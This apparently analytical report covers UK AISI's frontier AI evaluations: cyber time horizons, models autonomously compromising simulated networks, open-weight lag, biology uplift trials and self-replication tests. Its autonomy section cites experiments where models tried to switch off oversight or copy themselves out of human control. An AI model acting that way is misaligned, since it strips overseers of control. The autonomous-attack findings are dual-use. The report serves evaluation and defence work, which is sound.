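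AISI now tests at several budgets and recommends publishing the whole curve of success against spending, because no single budget is correct for judging risk. A low limit suits comparing models over several years. A high limit is closer to what a well-funded attacker could afford, and more attackers will be able to afford it as the price of tokens falls.

### Estimated times and a shortage of long tasks

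If the experts guessed every task to be half its true length, each model's real horizon would be twice the published one, but the doubling time would be unchanged, because going from 10 minutes to 20 is the same proportional rise as going from 20 to 40. Errors that grow with the length of the task are more harmful because they also distort the doubling time. If the short tasks had accurate times but the tasks estimated at eight hours really took four, progress would look faster than it was. If those long tasks really took 16 hours, it would look slower.

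The long tasks also have the least reliable times. AISI had only a few human timings for the six longest, and other experts might have been faster or slower. With only six tasks, a different selection might have suited the models better or worse. Leaving out one model at a time does not address this, because every model in the analysis faced the same tasks.

Human time may not be a good measure of how hard a task is for a model. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. In its own tests with the 2.5-million limit, it estimated the 80% horizon of the best models at roughly two hours, although Mythos Preview had a perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more under the same limit. Either the newest models fail on some much shorter tasks, or the trend line behind the estimate runs well below their results,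 or both. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even as the averages rose.

These problems make any particular horizon doubtful. They cast less doubt on the conclusion that horizons were doubling in months rather than years, because that held across several models, two success levels and METR's separate tasks. An error in the human times would have to grow steadily with task length to create such a trend by itself, and it could not explain why success rates also rose at each difficulty level.

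The trend may not fully carry over to real intrusions, because nobody defends the system in a capture-the-flag task. AISI tests whole attacks separately, on simulated networks such as The Last Ones. The capture-the-flag tasks also measure what a model does alone. AISI commissioned a separate study of how much AI helps people with less than expert skill, which became RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026).

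### How far open-weight models are behind

The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have always been closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's service. Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so the time defenders have to prepare is roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI published its first analysis of this lag for cyber skills. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the 70 tasks in the table of difficulty levels, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches when it used all 96 tasks and 50 million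 tokens.

AISI estimated that, overall, open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure comes from its simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. On these networks, DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further than the overall estimate suggests. On The Last Ones, it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new.

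When the best models improve quickly, a lag of a few months means a considerable difference in skill. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the time horizon of a model four months behind the leader would be a little over half as long as the leader's, and that of a model seven months behind would be about a third as long.

AISI noted several limits to the result. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. The comparison covers only cyber skills, and it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. This last limit matters for planning defences because both open-weight models matched closed ones from before that jump. GLM-5.2 took four months to catch up with Opus 4.6, but that does not mean an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview four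 months after April.

Other estimates of the lag measure different things. The Trends Report put it at four to eight months, using outside data on general ability. The lag was four months on a broad index of benchmarks and eight months on METR's time horizons. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

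The open-weight models were cheaper as well. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the actual costs may differ.

Another Chinese model overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores it at 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model has to turn known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The leading American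 models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The gap was widest at the most serious stage, *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months. All 41 flaws are in one piece of software, so the scores could differ for other kinds of attack.

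## Simulated attacks on whole networks

AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether models can get through a whole sequence of attack stages. Unlike separate capture-the-flag tasks, the stages of a real intrusion depend on the ones before them, so an attacker who gets stuck early never reaches the rest. The designers arrange each range's weaknesses into a chain, which AISI says starts after the attacker has gained access.

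Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute stopped relying on public capture-the-flag exercises because they were unrealistic, too simple for the most advanced systems, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

Small chances of failure at each step compound over a long attack. A model that got past each of 32 steps 95% of the time would finish only about 19% of its runs, while one that managed 99% would finish about 72%. The odds are better in real runs, because a model can retry a step or look for another way round. But if it cannot get past a step at all, the run ends there, even if the model would have found the later steps easy.

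### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has written most about a range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

No model had finished all 32 steps before April 2026, so every model's pass rate would have been zero. AISI therefore also measured how far each run got. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones and scores runs by their progress through them. The runs could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. Software condensed the earlier part of a long run so that the model could keep working.

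Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three runs account for most of its lead. Assuming each counted as all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

AISI ran both models ten times with the full budget. Several older models had only five such runs, and AISI never ran the oldest beyond 10 million tokens. All the models tested kept making progress as their budgets grew, so the oldest might have got somewhat further with more tokens.

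AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on *operational technology*, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, getting stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial ones. AISI pointed out that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A drawback of testing stages in a chain is that a model never attempts the stages after the one that stops it.

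In May, AISI reported results for a newer *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

### How uncertain three in ten is

Mythos Preview's first result was 3 successes in 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result is compatible with a model that seldom finishes the attack and with one that usually does.

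AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI reported 3 of 10.

The rise from three completions to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview is also weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, though it rests on only three runs.

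The uncertainty matters a good deal for how often an attacker would succeed, but less for whether a model can do the attack, because a single complete run settles that. With five independent tries, an attacker would get in at least once 29% of the time if the success rate were at the bottom of the interval, and more than 99% of the time if it were at the top. Failed tries carried no penalty on these two ranges, since there were no defenders and the model lost no marks for setting off alarms.

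AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview, once it had access to a company's network, could attack it by itself, at least if the network was small and weakly defended. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could do the same to well-defended networks. It also expected undefended ranges to become too easy to tell the best models apart, and planned new ones with monitoring, security software and people or systems responding to the attack. Zero Energy, the next range AISI reported on, had some of these defences.

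### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had not solved it in any attempt.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, helped review the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists some of the protections, including a separate computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. The company's office, management and research systems each had their own accounts and permissions.

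The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave no hints. They had to supply a scrambled form of the administrator's password as proof.

The designers of The Last Ones built a route to the goal into the network for the model to find, but AISI planted no route in Zero Energy. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the test is whether a model can discover a path in a network whose builders had already considered likely threats. A failure is hard to interpret because there might be no path to find. A success means more than it did on the earlier ranges, because there was no intended solution for the model to have learned from its training data, and it must have found something that the specialists had overlooked.

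The table compares the results on all three ranges. The last column gives the exact 95% interval for the success rate, calculated from the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, as reported in May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
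| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even if that run counted as a failure, the model would have succeeded in 11 of 12. Chance is therefore a much less plausible explanation for this result than for the difference between three and six completions on The Last Ones.

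The result surprised AISI. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but the models still beat them, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

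AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the target systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The range itself may explain some of the difference, because a model following a planted route has less need to do original research.

### Fifteen hours or five

GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens.

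Much of the press reported the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, which was shorter than the typical time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Engadget both put the shorter time in their headlines. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, gave both five hours and a cost of $50. These figures are accurate for the fastest run. Engadget and UNIAN also gave the typical time in their articles. The Jakarta Post wrote only that the model took just over five hours, so its readers could easily have taken that for the normal time.

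The median is the better guide to what the model usually does. The fastest time depends partly on the number of runs, since each extra run is another chance of a faster time. It still matters to an attacker who can run many copies at once and stop when the first succeeds, but that attacker has to pay for the slower copies too. Twelve copies, each costing about $50 over roughly the first five hours, would cost around $600.

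Either way, the cost is small for an attack on a company. The figures cover only the use of the model. They leave out the work of getting into a real network, which AISI had already done for the model.

### What made the range easier

The most awkward caveat is that a fault in the range's router let the models reach the network's protected systems from the start, though without login details. AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first. It called the models' actual starting position "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder had already got inside.

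So Zero Energy does not show that the models could have broken in from outside, and the missing stage might have stopped some of the runs. But the faulty router doesn't explain the whole result, because the models still had to take control of the research systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably faced the same fault, never did. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, and this one was in a network that specialists had spent months building and securing.

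There were other ways in which the range was easier than a well-run company network:

- The security software worked automatically, and no person or AI system investigated alarms or responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well with the software that ran the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

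The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. A security team would have plenty of time to notice a model that works for 15 hours, or for nearly two days, and Zero Energy did not test whether the models could stay hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, suggests that this skill had hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks about evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

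Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy had some protections switched off and Irregular used different targets. But the differing results are a reason to be careful with the word "hardened", which covers a wide range of defences.

Irregular's scores may help to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely. It averaged 94% on single tasks that simulated network attacks, a little below GPT-6 Astra's 100%. A small difference on single tasks can become a very large one over a whole attack, because a model that succeeded at 94% of such tasks would finish a chain of 20 about 29% of the time if it could not retry.

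It is less clear how other features of the range affected its difficulty. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts and security. Cloud services might have posed problems that the models never had to solve. The network also had no real users and none of the old systems that most companies accumulate. Careless users and neglected machines often make a network easy to attack, so their absence probably made the range harder in that respect.

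The goal was also narrow. An intruder who wanted to copy the company's research or disrupt its business would have had more to do after gaining control.

AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the success rates do not apply to the public versions. According to UNIAN, OpenAI said that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter limits and required separate verification for its cyber functions. The tests ran with no internet connection, and AISI monitored the models separately to keep them within bounds. The monitoring was an obvious precaution after the incident in AISI's own range testing, which it disclosed in August 2026.

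The result also does not show which company's models are best at simulated network attacks, because AISI reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models. It said that it expected to test other developers' models later. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the tests showed that the two Astra models were far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but Mythos Preview had finished a different and easier range.

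### "A floor, not a ceiling"

The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the two models can do. This is reasonable because better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Both models succeeded every time, so the range was not hard enough to find their limit.

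The results are a lower bound on the models' abilities only under the conditions of the test, not on their success against a real company or even a repaired version of Zero Energy, where both models might do worse. Mathur reports that AISI intends to isolate the parts of the network better in the next version and to test two starting positions, outside the network and inside it. These changes would separate the ability to get in from the ability to move on to the goal, which the router fault mixed together.

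### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

In a post published alongside AISI's results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called them a significant step up in capability. He said they did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

Haigh was more worried about ordinary organisations. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. This judgement comes from the NCSC's experience, not from the test, but it answers the objection that Zero Energy was too easy because AISI left out some protections.

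Haigh also thought that open-weight models, which people can run without safeguards, would probably reach skills like Astra's during 2027. He based this on AISI's work, which he said showed a lag of four to six months. The date is uncertain because AISI had warned in July that its lag estimate might not hold for the latest jumps in capability.

The NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security lists its practical recommendations, which include:

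- taking systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, and keeping a record of what remains exposed and who is responsible for it
- monitoring continuously for signs of an intrusion, and planning how to isolate and restore affected systems
- replacing or disconnecting old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and assuming until then that an attacker may already be inside them
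- using passkeys where possible, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, AISI had already recommended regular security updates, strong access controls and thorough logging. By December, the NCSC was asking organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days.

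## Chemistry and biology: expert knowledge and help in the laboratory

Making a chemical or biological weapon requires a person to work in a laboratory, whereas a model can attack a computer network by itself. A model's knowledge of chemistry and biology is therefore dangerous only to the extent that it helps someone do the laboratory work. AISI began by testing models' knowledge and has since moved towards testing how much they help with practical work, though it has published much less about this help than about models' written answers.

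### Written questions in 2024

In its May 2024 tests, AISI used more than 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology. The answers to the basic questions are in textbooks and on many websites. The advanced questions required either knowledge from particular research papers or laboratory experience. Some questions were worded as a novice might ask them and contained misconceptions that the model had to notice, while others were worded as if by specialists who wanted to work faster.

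Most of the five anonymous models scored about as well as the human specialists. Green did slightly worse, and Yellow gave partly complete answers more often than the specialists did. Results also varied within each area. Purple beat the specialists at suggesting experimental approaches to advanced biology problems, but when AISI asked how to program laboratory robots, models sometimes used functions that did not exist.

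In most areas of this comparison, only two or three specialists answered each question. For advanced biology, AISI had 11 specialists, each of whom answered only some of the questions. These samples are large enough to show that the models were not far behind people with doctorates, but too small to measure narrow differences reliably.

Paying people per answer can also lower the human score on hard questions, which makes the models look better by comparison. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes offering a fixed sum for each answer and a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some people typed a short wrong answer and moved on to the next. AISI found that working with people it already knew well helped somewhat.

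AISI compared its automated marker with human markers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *a* is the share of replies on which two markers agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). If chance alone would produce agreement on 38% of replies, the kappa of 0.52 between the automated marker and the human markers would mean that they agreed on about 70% of replies, and the kappa of 0.8 among the human markers would mean that they agreed on about 88%.

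The automated marker very rarely accepted wrong answers, so poor marking probably does not explain the models' high scores. It was weaker at marking partly correct answers, which makes the result for Yellow less certain than the others, because Yellow differed from the specialists mainly in how many partly complete answers it gave.

AISI has since checked its automated marker more systematically. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, human experts typically mark 50 of its answers from each question set. AISI compares their marks with the automated ones and looks for bias against human answers or particular models.

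### What "up to 60%" means

By December 2025, AISI had a biology question set and a chemistry question set, each with more than 280 questions. AISI made the questions difficult on purpose, so people with doctorates or similar professional experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, models first beat the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts in the third quarter of that year, and by December 2025 the best models exceeded the expert baseline "by up to 60%".

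The 60% is relative to the experts' score, not a difference in percentage points. On the chart behind the claim, AISI set the experts' score at 1.0, and the best biology result is about 1.6. The experts scored 38%, so the best model scored about 61%.

It is still a large improvement on 2022, when the models were 0.4 below the experts on the same scale (a score of about 23%).

The ratio depends on the experts' score as much as on the model's. If the biology experts had scored 48%, as the chemists did, the model's 61% would have been only 27% higher than the baseline. The model's score is fairly precise, because with 280 questions the standard error is at most about three percentage points.

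A high score is also weak evidence that a model could guide someone through an experiment. AISI wrote that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that researchers with doctorates provide.

### Written laboratory protocols

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes AISI's next kind of test, in which a model receives a general goal and has to write a complete, detailed protocol for reaching it. Writing one would take a human expert several hours. In some runs, a second copy of the model criticises the draft and the first copy revises it. AISI also varies the information available to the model, giving it no outside sources, a web search tool or relevant papers chosen by experts.

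Another model then grades the protocol from 0 to 10 using a rubric in which specialists have listed the requirements for each score. To earn a given score, the protocol must meet the requirements for that score and for every lower one. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail if someone followed it as written. AISI calls a protocol *feasible* if it scores 5 or more. In the published method, the model grades each protocol 10 times and AISI takes the median score.

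The marker stops at the first level whose requirements the protocol does not meet, so a single early omission can give an otherwise excellent protocol a low score. AISI therefore also gives partial credit, which shows how much of the necessary material the protocol contained.

The published example, genetically engineering petunias to resist a pesticide, was harmless. The automated marker rated 86% of the protocols by OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts marked a small sample of the protocols rated feasible and lowered more than 70% of the scores. Many of these protocols gave a generic component where the rubric required a specific one, and the automated marker had accepted it.

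A lower mark does not necessarily mean failure, since a protocol that drops from 8 to 6 is still feasible. But the marker is too generous so often that 86% looks like an overestimate. Pencharz and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which the marker wrongly gives a low score to a protocol that uses a sound method the rubric's writers did not think of.

For the Trends Report, AISI used three protocol tasks, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, and withheld the details to prevent misuse. It first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI also arranged for selected protocols to be tried in a real laboratory and reports that these proved feasible.

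The laboratory checks are important because they test the scores against something other than another model's grading. They do not show what share of all protocols scoring 5 or more would work, because AISI tried only selected ones. They also do not show that a beginner could follow the instructions.

### Troubleshooting and plasmid design

Even a good protocol often fails the first time, and someone then has to work out why. Pencharz and colleagues thought this troubleshooting was likely to be a major obstacle in the laboratory, and that a test of written plans would miss it.

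AISI has a separate set of questions about common problems with experiments. A model first beat the human experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did so. The biology experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, which works out to about 84%.

Other questions include a photograph, such as a petri dish or an instrument reading, and ask what has gone wrong, as a novice might. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks with photographs. In the second quarter of 2025 a model beat them for the first time, on two of the tasks. These questions are closer to laboratory work than the text-only ones, but AISI chose the pictures and wrote the questions, whereas a real beginner must first notice that something is wrong and then photograph the right thing.

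Models did less well at designing *plasmids*, rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The task is done on a computer, and the models had web search and specialised software. When AISI told them which database entries they needed, the best models retrieved the correct DNA sequences every time. Models also became better at finding sequences that AISI had not named. But they struggled to complete a whole design, making mistakes such as joining the parts in the wrong order.

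AISI wrote that help from AI might nevertheless shorten plasmid design from weeks to days. The saving would presumably be greatest for someone who could recognise and correct a faulty design, and a novice might not notice the fault.

In AISI's internal laboratory studies, some novices succeeded at difficult practical tasks when they had access to a model, and those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The Trends Report gives no success rates for these studies, so it is impossible to tell how much the model contributed. Heavier use may not have caused the success, since people who are determined to finish may both ask more questions and work harder.

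### 4.7 times the odds

AISI's most precise published figure on help for non-experts comes from a task in which participants wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, or recreating it from its genetic material. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

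The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Odds 4.7 times as high would be 1.175, which is a probability of 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%. The people with a model would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times.

The two measures differ more as success becomes more common. The table shows what AISI's odds ratio would mean for three hypothetical success rates in the internet group.

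| Success rate with the internet only | Success rate with a model | Range for odds ratios of 2.8 to 7.9 | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 |

AISI's Trends Report gives the odds ratio but not the two groups' success rates, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth, though the benefit is substantial in all three.

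Some press coverage treated a 4.7-fold increase in odds as the same increase in probability. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models make it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write a feasible protocol, which would be roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded. Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the 4.7 figure is about writing protocols, and AISI described its laboratory work as a check on selected protocols that AI had written.

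### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent trial that tested whether novices with AI models could do the practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without any AI tools.

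The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

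Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Refusals are unlikely to explain the result, because the models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

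But the small numbers do not fully explain why the trial's result differs from AISI's. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.7, about 25% of the AI group would have finished, or 19 people instead of four. The AI group would then have been 3.8 times as likely to finish as the internet group. The trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

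Other results from the trial were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, and that difference was statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with either a useful benefit or a small disadvantage. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group at 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start tasks and make progress, although they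 didn't help more people finish.

### How both results can be right

AISI's participants had to write a plan, whereas those in the trial had to carry one out. *Tacit knowledge* is what people learn by doing or watching, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or recognise healthy cells by eye. It is hard to convey in writing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show these things.

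A plan also gives less of an advantage when everyone has weeks to find one. Suppose nine in ten people in both groups eventually found workable instructions, but only 7% of those had the practical skill to follow them to the end. About 6% of each group would finish, even if the people with AI had found their instructions much sooner. These numbers are made up, but they fit the trial's finding that AI sped up the early steps more than it raised the number of people who finished.

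A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States started from the same idea. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the main barrier for untrained people is often skill, not knowledge.

The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. In the trial's genetic engineering task, they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. This resembles the weakness AISI found in plasmid design. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

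People using a model may also perform worse than the model does on its own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI models did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. Hindustan Times reports that on one test of virology troubleshooting, novices using AI scored 28% and leading experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models, but the novices probably didn't use much of what their models could do.

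Something similar may have happened in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, so they never used the skill that AISI had tested with photographs. All participants had received only four hours of training in using AI. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, which seems to conflict with AISI's internal studies. But the estimate was so uncertain that heavy users could have had more than twice the odds of success.

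The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. It also provides little evidence about people who already have training. A specialist could recognise wrong answers, ask better questions and do the practical work without help, and so might gain more from the same model than a novice.

AISI concluded in the Trends Report that some barriers that restrict risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". Its results support this well for the knowledge and planning that people can get in writing, but less well for practical skill. On practical skill, AISI has published only a general statement about its own studies, and the largest public trial found at most a modest benefit.

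### Newer models

Neither the trial nor AISI's 2025 figures can show how much a model from late 2026 would help a novice. The Trends Report covered models released up to October 2025, and the AI group in the trial had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last third of the sessions. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the results a "snapshot" of mid-2025, meant as a baseline for later studies. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may become better at using them.

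In October 2026, AISI tested data filtering on open-weight protein models as a way to keep dangerous abilities out of them. The test did not measure how much models help people in the laboratory. AISI had said in the Trends Report that it planned to measure how AI affects the pace of scientific research and how much AI helps a wider range of users with complex tasks.

In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the UK had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

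## Autonomy: software work, AI research tasks and self-replication

In the laboratory trials, people did the work and models advised them. AISI also measures how much a model can do by itself, without anyone checking each step. When it published its first technical results in May 2024, AISI said it tests this because a person could direct such a model to do something harmful, and because a model could take actions that nobody intended.

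By December 2025, AISI was also tracking the abilities a model would need to escape human control. It called this outcome uncertain but potentially catastrophic and irreversible, and noted that many experts take it seriously.

### Capability and tendency

AISI's autonomy tests measure *capability*, meaning what a model can do when someone gives it a task and the tools to complete it. They don't measure *tendency*, meaning what a model does without an instruction, and a model can be capable of something it has no tendency to do.

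Testing capability first makes sense because a model that cannot copy itself to another computer will not do so, whatever its tendencies. A developer can use evidence that a model lacks this ability in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. That argument fails once a model can copy itself. Safety then depends on whether the model would do so unprompted and whether a person would tell it to.

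In *RepliBench*, an April 2025 post introducing a set of self-replication tests, AISI suggested that a lack of ability might be the main thing stopping models from replicating themselves. It pointed to experiments in which models tried to switch off oversight, or to copy themselves out of human control, to reach a goal. These experiments show that models can behave this way under certain conditions, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

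### Software tasks

In May 2024, AISI ran its agent tests on three of its five anonymous models. AISI reported that Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, such as setting up a web server. Green completed less than 10%, and AISI did not test it on longer tasks. Purple and Blue finished none of the tasks that would take an expert more than four hours, such as building a web application, though some runs reached the first milestones.

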